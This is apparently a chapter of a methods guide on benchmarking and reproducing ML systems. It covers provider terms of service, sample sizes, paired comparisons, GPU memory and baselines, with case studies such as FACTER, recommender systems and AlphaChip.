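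In Google Cloud's *Service Terms*, as they stood in June 2026, customers may publish benchmark results on four conditions:

- The customer runs the tests itself and does not let a third party run them.
- The publication includes everything that others need to replicate the tests.
- The customer lets Google test the customer's own public products and publish the results.
- Anyone testing on behalf of a very large cloud provider first gets Google's written consent.

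A university group can meet most of these terms easily. The second is harder to meet for the news classifier, because the researcher cannot publish the test articles. Publishing the article numbers, prompts and settings would let another licence holder repeat the test, but it is unclear from the terms whether that is enough. A co-author at another university might also count as a third party, and could avoid the question by opening a separate account.

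These terms can change. A post on a Google developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes a different version of the same section, one that required Google's written consent before any publication. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI products and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider change them at any time, so it helps to save a dated copy on the first day of testing.

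### What model providers restrict

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall reported that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking. Only one of the six does so explicitly.

| Terms | Providers |
|---|---|
| An explicit limit on benchmarking | Cohere |
| A ban on competing uses that might also cover benchmarking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI |
| Neither | Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 |

Six of the nine providers have terms that could restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's explicitly ban it, forbidding use of the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. That might cover a company that tests a rival's model against its own, but it doesn't obviously cover a student who compares models for a paper. The count of six depends on one person's reading of the contracts, although a co-author later checked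 the evidence.

Abraham and Bucknall cite one case to show that the broad clauses matter. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. But Anthropic told *WIRED* it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The case shows that a provider will act against a competitor, but it is weak evidence that a provider would act against an academic.

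The terms also depend on how the researcher gets access. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking", but someone who downloads the same weights and runs them on a university computer has not agreed to that restriction. Google Cloud's conditions for publishing benchmarks are separate from the terms of Google's Gemini API. The researcher therefore needs to read the contract for the specific account that will run the test.

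Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal "safe harbor" for good-faith benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

### Bans on training with a model's outputs

Many contracts also restrict what customers can do with a model's answers. This matters for the news classifier if its second step learns from summaries that the language model wrote. Henderson and Lemley (2024) collected the wording of several such bans in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, and the table applies four of them to the classifier. The wording dates from 2023 and 2024, so a researcher should check the current version.

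| Product | What the terms forbade | Would this cover the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Probably not, since it only sorts news |
| Anthropic's models | Developing competing products or services, "including" training AI models | Unclear, because the ban might cover training any model |
| Microsoft Copilot | Using the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service | Probably, if the authors offer the classifier as a service |
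| Llama 2 | Using outputs to improve any other large language model | Only if the classifier is itself a large language model |

Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

The bans apply most clearly to a researcher who replaces a closed model by training an open one to imitate its answers. This is a common way to make a substitute, and Henderson and Lemley describe a large number of datasets and models made this way despite the terms.

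A provider's terms can also limit what a researcher may submit. Of the 86 products that Newman and Sawicki examined, 64 required users to promise that they had the right to let the provider use whatever they submitted. A licence for a news archive may not give the researcher that right. Newman and Sawicki left out cloud services such as Google Cloud AI, and paid APIs may have better terms, but the researcher should still compare the archive licence with the provider's terms before sending any articles.

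### Research-only licences

A research-only licence lets people study a model or dataset but not use it commercially. Its conditions can also apply to models built from the licensed material. Stanford researchers made the language model Alpaca in 2023 by training Meta's first LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. They allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA had a non-commercial licence and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models.

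Before building on such a model, the researcher should find out:

- whether the licence depends on the user's employer or on the purpose of the work
- whether others may receive the retrained weights, and under what licence
- whether the licence restricts the model's outputs as well as its weights
- whether a company that funds the research may use the results

A company's employees may be unable to check a result that any university could check, because some model weights, such as AlphaFold 3's, are licensed only for academic use. Cohere's policy for its open-weight model Aya Expanse forbids generating data for commercial purposes, and lists benchmarking as one of those purposes.

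### Whether the terms are enforceable

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable in the United States, partly because copyright probably protects neither model weights nor model outputs. Weights are numbers produced by a training program, and courts may see them as purely functional. No human wrote the outputs, and several companies disclaim ownership of them or assign them to the user. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights, so it means little if the owner has no rights.

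A company could sue for breach of contract instead. But federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, and courts in parts of the country will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If the researchers who built the news classifier published their 48,000 summaries, someone who downloaded them but never used the API would not be bound by its terms. Courts might also reject a ban on competing models under antitrust law. As of 2024, model developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an order to stop.

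This argument has limits for a researcher who needs the model. The provider can close an account without winning a lawsuit, and losing access could end the reproduction. The researcher also agreed to the terms, unlike the stranger who downloaded the summaries. Henderson and Lemley describe the law as unsettled, and their analysis concerns the United States.

Their copyright argument also fits benchmarking clauses less well, because a ban on publishing test results does not forbid copying weights or outputs. In 2003, a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from telling customers that they could not publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. But the court objected to the clause's misleading wording, so a clearly worded ban might survive.

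Terms can deter people even if a court would reject them. Newman and Sawicki cite research showing that the deterrent effect can persist after a term becomes void. They also found that the terms for 75 of the 86 products required users to cover some of the provider's losses, and in 64 of these, breaking the terms could trigger that obligation. A university's lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a term is enforceable.

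Written permission is more useful than a good legal argument. The request should name the product, the test and the planned publication, and ask the company to confirm that the results can be published without its approval. If the company refuses or does not reply, the researcher can report that and use an open-weight model whose licence allows the test.

### Scores borrowed because of the terms

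In *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020) at IBM compared the company's Watson Assistant with other services that detect what a chatbot user wants. They write that most providers' terms prohibit any kind of benchmarking, so they ran Watson themselves and copied the other services' scores from an earlier study by Arora and colleagues.

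The table gives average accuracy in percent on three sets of real customer messages.

| System | Accuracy | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson Assistant, new version | 73.8 | Qi and colleagues |
| Haptik | 73.0 | Arora and colleagues |
| BERT, an open model | 71.9 | Arora and colleagues |
| Google Dialogflow | 69.2 | Arora and colleagues |
| RASA, an open-source program | 67.4 | Arora and colleagues |
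| Microsoft LUIS | 59.9 | Arora and colleagues |

Copying the scores was reasonable because the earlier study had used the same public test sets, and Qi and colleagues clearly labelled the scores they copied. They also followed the earlier set-up, including its threshold for accepting an answer. But they could not check whether the other services had improved since then. Watson's lead over Haptik could also easily be chance, since the three test sets contain only 958 messages in total. Arora and colleagues worked at Haptik, so staff at the companies behind the top two systems had each tested their own product.

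Qi and colleagues ran RASA on other datasets and could have run it on these three as well, to check the borrowed numbers without breaking anyone's terms. A score near 67.4% would have shown that their set-up matched the earlier one.

### What a trial account can hide

When the terms allow testing, a researcher without funds may have to use a free trial. Google Cloud, for example, offers new customers $300 in credits. Trials have limits that affect the results.

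| Limit | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A quota, such as 50 requests a day | The trial ends before the test does | Shuffle the test items first, so that any completed part is a random sample |
| A time limit, such as two weeks | There is no time to repeat a run or fix a mistake | Debug the script on a free model before starting the trial |
| Reduced features, such as a 300-word limit | The service sees only the start of each article | Pay for a short subscription, or shorten the articles for every system |
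| An undisclosed version | The trial may use a different model from the paid product | Ask the company, and describe the score as the trial's |
| Access granted by the vendor | The company may adjust the account or expect to approve the results | Ask for an ordinary account, and agree in writing that the vendor has no veto |

Previews of unfinished products are even less stable. Google Cloud's terms let the company change or withdraw a preview at any time without notice, so a score obtained with one may be impossible to repeat a week later.

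The quota should determine the design of the test. A trial account that allows 50 requests a day for 14 days provides 700 requests. If the researcher uses 50 to check that the script works with the service and 100 to measure how much its answers vary, 550 are left, enough for 500 test articles and 50 retries of failed requests. Opening a second account would double the quota but would probably break the service's terms.

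Testing can also make a secret test set unsuitable for later tests, because the provider might train its next model on the articles. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, the terms of 73 products gave the provider a licence to whatever users submitted, and 68 of those let the provider use it for more than serving that user. The provider would not have the articles' correct topics unless the researcher sent those too. The researcher should turn off data sharing where possible and keep some articles back for a later test.

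Comparisons of programs that claim to detect AI-written text often depend on which programs researchers can access. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tested 12 publicly available tools and two commercial systems, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. They used 54 documents, including human writing, AI writing, and AI writing that a person or program had reworded. None of the 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy, and only five exceeded 70%.

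The 54 documents were enough to show that the tools were unreliable, but not to rank the best ones, because each document accounts for 1.9 percentage points of a tool's score. The results apply only to the versions available in early 2023.

### How many test items are enough

For a score that is a percentage of correct answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. With 500 items and 80% accuracy, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true accuracy on articles of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

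Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

| Test items | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points |
| 8,000 | 0.9 points |

At 50 requests a day, 2,000 articles would take 40 days, so a two-week trial is too short to reach that precision. With 54 documents and 75% accuracy, the margin of error for the detectors above is about 12 percentage points.

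A small test can still reveal a large effect. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. With 91 essays, the margin of error is about ten points, which is small compared with the gap between the two groups.

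The formula assumes that the items are a random sample. Five hundred articles about one election would give a misleadingly small margin of error, because a classifier that gets one of them wrong will probably get similar ones wrong too. The formula also leaves out variation between runs.

### Testing every system on the same items

A comparison of systems is much more precise when they all label the same articles. Suppose classifier A labels 400 of 500 articles correctly (80%) and classifier B labels 385 correctly (77%). Their answers overlap as follows.

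| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

The 455 articles on which both are right or both are wrong do not favour either classifier. The difference comes from the other 45, of which A wins 30 and B wins 15. The margin for the three-point difference is

1.96 × √(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)² / 500) / 500

or about 2.6 points. A's true lead is therefore probably between 0.4 and 5.6 points.

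If the researcher had tested each classifier on a different 500 articles, the margin would have been about 5.1 points, so B might well have been better. Reducing it to 2.6 points would have taken about 1,900 articles for each classifier. Using the same articles for both requires nothing extra and prevents one classifier from getting an easier set.

The researcher needs to save every answer for this calculation, because the two totals do not show how the answers overlap. If one trial ends after 430 articles, the comparison should use the 430 that both systems labelled. Copied scores usually come without individual answers, so readers often cannot do this calculation for a table like the one from Qi and colleagues.

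### How much GPU memory training needs

An open-weight model that runs on the researcher's own computer has no request quota, but it needs enough GPU memory. Training takes much more than running the model does. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is of the gradients, which indicate how to change the weight to reduce the loss, and the other is of their squares. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2020), in *ZeRO*, add up the memory for a common set-up:

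| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit copy for most calculations | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy that Adam updates | 4 |
| Average gradient | 4 |
| Average squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training a model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 GB of memory, while a standard H100 has 80 GB. The 112 GB doesn't include the activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for calculating gradients, which take more memory as the texts get longer or the batches get larger. Running the same model in 16-bit precision takes about 14 GB for the weights, so a researcher may be able to test a model on a computer that could not train it.

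The next table lists ways to reduce the total, again before activations.

| Approach | Memory | Does it change the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Full training of 7 billion weights | 112 GB | No |
| Full training with Adam's averages in 8 bits | 70 GB | Slightly |
| Adapters on a 16-bit model | About 15 GB | Yes, if the original trained every weight |
| Adapters on a 4-bit model | 4 to 5 GB | Yes, and the compressed model also differs slightly |
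| Full training of 1 billion weights | 16 GB | Yes, it is a different model |

Some other techniques save memory without changing the calculation, apart from rounding. The program can split the weights and Adam's averages between several GPUs, or move some of them to the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower. Activation checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them when they are needed, which typically makes training about a third slower. A researcher who wants to match a published result should try these techniques first.

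### Gradient accumulation

Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed for activations. Suppose the paper used batches of 256 articles but only 32 fit on the GPU. The program processes eight groups of 32, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once. For the news classifier, this gives the same update as one batch of 256, because the loss on one article does not depend on the other articles.

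A program that splits a batch into smaller groups to fit a GPU's memory still has to average the loss correctly. In October 2024, the software company Unsloth reported that widely used training libraries averaged the loss within each group and then averaged the groups, which gave the wrong result when groups contained different amounts of text. If one group has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller group counts nine times as much. The libraries' developers fixed the problem, but someone who installs an old version to match a paper might bring it back. Models with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the current group, also behave differently with smaller groups.

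Gradient accumulation does not reproduce large-batch contrastive training. CLIP was trained to match each image with its own caption among all the captions in a batch of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. If the batch is split into 128 groups of 256, each image is compared with only 255. Each update still uses the same number of image-caption pairs, but the matching task is much easier, so the model may learn less from it.

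Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a way around this in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*:

1. Process the whole batch in small groups and save only the final vector for each image and caption, not the activations.
2. Compare all the vectors and calculate how the loss would change with each one.
3. Process each small group again, this time with its activations, and use the results of step 2 to calculate the gradients.
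4. Add up the gradients and update the weights once.

This gives the same update as the large batch but requires two forward passes over all the data in it. A researcher rebuilding a contrastive method should check whether the training library does this or only ordinary accumulation, since the setting may have the same name in both cases.

### Precision, adapters and smaller models

Training in 16-bit precision usually gives nearly the same result as 32-bit training, and many papers already use it. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 represents values more precisely, while bfloat16 covers a much wider range and is less likely to fail when gradients become very small or large. The researcher should use the paper's format if it is known. If it isn't, the researcher can do a short run in each of 32-bit and 16-bit precision and check whether the losses drift apart.

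Compressing a model to 4 bits is a bigger change. The researcher can measure its effect by running the compressed and full models on the same few hundred validation articles. If the full model doesn't fit on any available GPU, the researcher could rent a larger one for an hour.

Adapters are small sets of new weights that are trained while the original model stays fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Most of the memory saving comes from storing gradients and Adam's averages only for the new weights.

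Whether adapters match full training depends on the task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA in its usual low-rank settings did substantially worse than full training on programming and mathematics, though the model kept more of its other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets if every layer had adapters, but needed a learning rate about ten times as high. A researcher who switches to adapters but keeps the original paper's learning rate may therefore blame the method for a failure caused by the learning rate.

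Adapters would probably work well for the news classifier because its training set is fairly small, at 40,000 articles. They are a poor replacement for training from scratch because they depend on what the original model has already learned.

Using a smaller model takes the least compute but often changes the result the most. It can show whether the code works, but a technique that helps a model with 1 billion weights may do nothing for one with 7 billion. In the CLIP rebuilds, for example, the shortfall with LAION-400M grew with the size of the model. Testing two or three small sizes is more informative than testing one, because it can show whether the gain shrinks as the models grow. If it does, the gain may not hold at the paper's size.

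### What academics can run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or lower on a scale of 1 to 5. Because the survey was small and is now two years old, it shows what kinds of problems academics face more reliably than how common those problems are.

Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 192 GPU-days. In the same study, Khandelwal and colleagues found that four newer GPUs could train it with the same settings in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, using techniques such as activation checkpointing and splitting the model's data between GPUs. This reduced the GPU-days by more than 60%. Some of the reduction came from better hardware, but the choice of techniques also made a large difference.

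At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 72 GPU-days would cost about $4,300. Repeating the run because of a mistake found on the last day would cost the same again. Before starting, the researcher can time a few hundred steps to estimate how long the paper's full number of steps would take, and check that the program can resume from a checkpoint if the cluster stops the job.

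## Comparing systems fairly when they were not equally available

A researcher may want to compare a new program, a rebuilt news classifier, an open-weight model run on a university computer, and a commercial service whose contract forbids testing. If all the scores go into one column, the ranking may depend more on how the researcher got each score than on which system is better.

### Four ways to handle a missing system

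When a system cannot simply be rerun, the researcher has four choices, and each brings its own bias.

| Choice | Advantage | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the published score | The authors ran their own system, probably at its best | Favours the system that had the easier test or the more lenient scoring |
| Reimplement the system | Every system faces the same test | Counts against the rebuilt system, which may have bugs and less tuning |
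| Use a substitute model or dataset | Every system faces the same test | Either direction, depending on the substitute |
| Leave the system out | No misleading number in the table | Favours the system that ends up first |

Comparisons are biased against reimplemented systems partly because researchers have little incentive to look for bugs in them. A rebuilt baseline that scores five points too low makes the researcher's own system look better. The effect of a substitute is harder to predict because, as the CLIP rebuilds showed, the same substitute can help on one test and hurt on another.

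### A copied score in the FACTER reproduction

FACTER is a 2025 method for making language models' film recommendations fairer. It checks whether the recommendations change when only the user's gender, age or occupation changes. If they change too much, it adds instructions to the prompt, for example to stop steering women towards romance films. The FACTER paper compares it with UP5, which trains extra inputs for a model instead of rewriting the prompt.

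In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FACTER but could not run UP5. UP5 starts from a pre-trained model that its public repository does not include, and training a new one would have exceeded the team's budget. The repository also lacks UP5's changes to a standard software library. The team wrote to UP5's authors and got no reply, so they copied UP5's scores from the FACTER paper.

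The scores below are NDCG on a standard set of film ratings. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant films nearer the top of its list.

| System | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.458 | 0.035 |
| UP5 | 0.427 | Not run |
| FACTER | 0.445 | 0.029 |

Placing UP5's copied score of 0.427 next to FACTER's reproduced 0.029 would make UP5 seem about 15 times as good, although FACTER was slightly ahead in the original paper. The score of the plain prompt, which uses no special method, also fell by a factor of 13, so the copied and reproduced scores probably don't measure the same thing.

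Miró López-Feliu and colleagues suspect the scoring. The original paper does not explain which films count as correct or how closely a title has to match. The released code allows one correct film per user, but the published scores rule that out because NDCG is higher than recall. With one correct film, recall is 1 whenever the film appears in the list, and NDCG is at most 1, so NDCG could never be higher. The team guessed that the correct films were the next ten that each user reviewed.

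Another copied figure, the original paper's 28 fairness violations for UP5, is just as hard to use. The reproduction team counted 9 violations for FACTER against a threshold that FACTER raises after each violation, and 35 against a fixed threshold. UP5 therefore looks worse than FACTER by the first count and better by the second, and the original paper does not make clear which kind of threshold it used.

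A copied score can also look plausible by coincidence. In a second experiment, the team asked the model to rank 40 films that included the correct ones. FACTER scored 0.438, close to UP5's 0.427, but this task was much easier.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues handled the problem well by keeping original and reproduced scores in separate columns and drawing no conclusions from UP5's numbers. The earlier advice to rerun a simple baseline also applies when copying published scores. If the rerun score doesn't match the published one, the other scores in that table don't belong in the researcher's ranking.

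### Correct scores from different tests

Even a score that other people can reproduce may be unsuitable for copying into a comparison. In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) examined programs that recognise emotions in speech. Many researchers test such programs on IEMOCAP, which contains recordings of ten speakers and has no standard test set. Some put the same speakers in the training and test sets, so a program can learn the voices as well as the emotions.

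Antoniou and colleagues retrained several programs under a common protocol, with different speakers in the training and test sets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of these programs.

| Program | Published score | Common protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Li | 73.7 | 63.8 |
| Aftab and colleagues | 70.2 | 71.4 |

Antoniou and colleagues followed Zhu and Li's protocol and got almost the same score that Zhu and Li had published. But that protocol mixed speakers and replaced the "happy" recordings with "excited" ones. Comparing the two published scores would put Zhu and Li's program 3.5 points ahead, but it was 7.6 points behind on the same test.

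Mixing speakers can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues reported that one of their programs scored 79.6% with shared speakers and 73.0% with new ones.

### How extra tuning creates a lead

Testing every system on the same data is still unfair if one of them gets more tuning. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A researcher tries 50 random settings for the new system and five for the baseline, and reports the best score for each.

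If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. The new program therefore gets an average lead of 1.09 standard deviations, or 0.54 points, without being any better.

| Settings tried | Expected gain over an average setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 20 | 0.93 points |
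| 50 | 1.12 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |

The new program also leads 91% of the time, because each of the 55 tries is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them are from the new program. This holds even if the scores don't follow a normal distribution.

Choosing the settings on validation articles removes only part of the problem. Some of the variation between settings is noise, and a lead that comes from noise disappears on new test articles. The rest reflects real differences between settings, and the baseline's best settings may be among those nobody tried. If half of the variance is noise, about 0.27 of the 0.54 points will remain on the test set.

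The simplest remedy is to give every system the same number of tries on the same validation articles. If one system takes ten times as long to train as another, equal computing time may be fairer, but the researcher should then report both the time and the number of tries.

A researcher who has already run 50 tries for the new program can correct the comparison without any more training, as long as all the scores are saved. Sort them from lowest to highest. If someone had picked five of the 50 at random, the probability that the score in position i would have been the best of the five is

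C(i − 1, 4) / C(50, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top score has a 10% chance, the next one 9.2%, and so on. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected best of five, which the researcher can compare with the baseline's best of five.

### Simple baselines in recommender systems

The best-known evidence on weak baselines comes from research on recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural-network methods published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They looked for working code and at least one of the original datasets, wrote to a method's authors if anything was missing, and waited 30 days for a reply. They could reproduce seven of the 18 methods (39%). They did not try to rewrite missing code, so the 39% does not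 measure how often reimplementation succeeds.

They then compared the seven methods with simple ones, such as recommending whatever similar users liked. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), which had beaten every baseline in its original paper. The table gives the percentage of users for whom a hidden item appeared among the first five suggestions.

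| Method | Research articles | Pinterest images | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
| What similar users liked | 82.1 | 68.9 | 35.1 |
| Random walk between users and items | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

CMN's original paper did not explain how the baselines were tuned. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. For CMN they used the published settings, which is reasonable because the data and code were the same, but nobody knows how many settings had been tried to find them. The results are therefore good evidence that CMN was no better than the simple methods on the first two datasets, and weaker evidence that it was worse.

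These figures are old, but later work found a similar pattern. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) reported that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. This is not independent confirmation, because the work came from largely the same team and covered the same years.

In a more recent example from another group, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues reproduced FACTER and added a baseline that the original paper lacked, a fixed prompt telling the model to be fair. When ranking 40 films, the model had 56 violations against the fixed threshold with this prompt and 60 with the full FACTER method. On Amazon reviews, the counts were 91 and 89. FACTER's repeated rewriting of the prompt seems to have added little in this task, although it might help in others.

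### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

There is a dispute over whether outsiders fairly tested a Google program for designing computer chips. The program, now called AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Google described it in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and published a paper about it in *Nature* in June 2021.

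AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then arranges clusters of small logic cells around them. A formula combines the length of the wires, the density of the cells and the congestion of the wiring into one cost, and a lower cost earns AlphaChip a higher reward. In the *Nature* paper, Google's researchers reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. They also reported that it beat two older methods:

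- Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that lower the cost, along with some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck.
- RePlAce, an academic program, treats the blocks as electric charges that push each other apart.

Google posted code in January 2022 that gave outsiders most of the method, but it supplied two parts only as compiled programs, including the one that calculates the cost function. Outsiders had little of the data, because most of the chips in the paper were secret designs for TPUs, Google's own AI processors.

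In February 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, posted the first version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They worked out what the compiled programs did, wrote open versions, and trained Google's method from scratch on public designs. Simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than Google's method. Andrew Kahng, one of the group's senior members, had helped create RePlAce, so both sides had a stake in the outcome.

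#### Google's objections and the critics' reply

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the *Nature* paper, objected within weeks (The Register, 2023). *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) later set out the full case. Their main complaint was that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is trained on other chips before it is used on a new one. Google had pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. On Ariane, an open processor design, a pre-trained version took six hours to reach the quality that a version without pre-training reached in 48.

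The critics answered that Google's repository had lacked pre-training scripts and that its notes described training from scratch as equally good or better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the code had always supported pre-training, since pre-training only means running the method on several chips. Google released a pre-trained version in 2024, and the critics tested it in an update that a journal accepted in December 2025.

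| Google's objection | What the update changed | What is still different |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from Google's pre-trained version | The public test designs may not resemble the TPU blocks it practised on |
| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 processes, still 8 GPUs | Half of Google's hardware |
| Training stopped too early | 400 rounds, twice the number Google suggested | Some runs still failed |
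| Old 45 and 12 nm chip technology | Added 7 nm designs | No designs from current commercial chips |
| Rewritten code might contain errors | Google's own program calculated all final costs | Annealing still used the rewritten code during its search |

Cheng and colleagues consider all these objections answered. On hardware, they cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which found that eight GPUs were enough for good results and that adding data-collection processes mainly made training faster. The argument is reasonable, but it is not equivalent to running the original set-up.

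The most useful results are for Google's public version of Ariane and for larger designs made from copies of it. The table gives the cost, so lower is better.

| Design | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Two copies, 266 macros | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Four copies, 532 macros | Failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |

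Google published a figure of 0.787 for Ariane, and the critics got a slightly better result with Google's method. This makes it unlikely that the critics made a serious mistake in training.

The table also shows that Google was right about pre-training. With two copies of Ariane, pre-training reduced annealing's lead from 0.147 to 0.006, and with four copies, AlphaChip did not work without it. A comparison that skipped pre-training was unfair on large designs, but including it did not put AlphaChip ahead.

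Annealing's remaining leads in cost are small enough to be chance. On another design, repeated runs of annealing and of AlphaChip from scratch each had a standard deviation of about 0.010 in cost. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.014, which is at least as large as any of the three leads over the pre-trained version. Annealing's wires were 12% to 14% shorter on all three designs, which is harder to attribute to chance because wire length varied by only about 1.5% between repeated runs.

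Nine further tests used three other public designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had the lowest cost in six of the nine tests. Annealing and AlphaChip were closer on timing, which affects how fast a chip can run. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had less total timing violation in six of the nine tests, but their table supports at most five. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final chip measurements in five of the six tests with larger designs.

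AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one of the larger designs, it ran for 64 hours on a GPU server and five other servers, while annealing ran for 11 hours on one server. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

The tuning was not equal either. The critics improved their annealing program between the two versions of the study, which lowered its cost by up to 26% on one design, but ran AlphaChip almost entirely on its default settings. They did double its training time and changed one weight on the advice of Google's engineers. Comparing a new method with a strong baseline is the right way to test whether it is an advance, but a team that knew AlphaChip as well as the critics know annealing might have got better results from it.

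#### What remains unresolved

On public designs, the evidence is now fairly strong that a good annealing program at least matches the released version of AlphaChip and needs much less compute. Nobody outside Google can check the results on TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. This suggests that Google's engineers find AlphaChip useful, but it doesn't suggest that AlphaChip would beat the critics' annealing program on the same blocks.

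AlphaChip may also do better inside Google because it is pre-trained there on more relevant chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes pre-training on blocks from earlier TPU generations before designing the next. Outsiders have no such collection of blocks. When the critics pre-trained AlphaChip on variants of one large design, three of their five attempts failed, and they could not tell whether more compute would have helped.

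Another problem is that the cost formula only loosely predicts the quality of the finished chip, so a method could score better on it without producing a better chip. On one 7 nm design, the formula's rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and 0.09 with total timing violation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues respond that weak correlations of this kind are common in machine learning. They had also objected that the earlier study measured the correlation only among low-cost layouts, and the update does the same.

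*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and published an addendum in 2024. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting. But the addendum did not give outsiders the TPU designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no other group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* results. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats matching human experts as an open problem.

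### How omission changes a ranking

Leaving out a strong system can make a weaker one look like the best available. The original CMN paper did not compare CMN with a list of the most popular items, although adding that list would have taken a few lines of code. The list beat every other method on the product reviews by more than 12 points.

Omitting a system can even change the order of those that remain. Suppose a paper ranks three systems by their average position on five datasets. On two datasets the order is A, C, B, and on the other three it is B, A, C. A averages 1.6 and B averages 1.8, so A leads. Without C, A still averages 1.6 but B averages 1.4, so B leads. Researchers can avoid this by comparing systems in pairs, since the result for A and B then doesn't depend on C.

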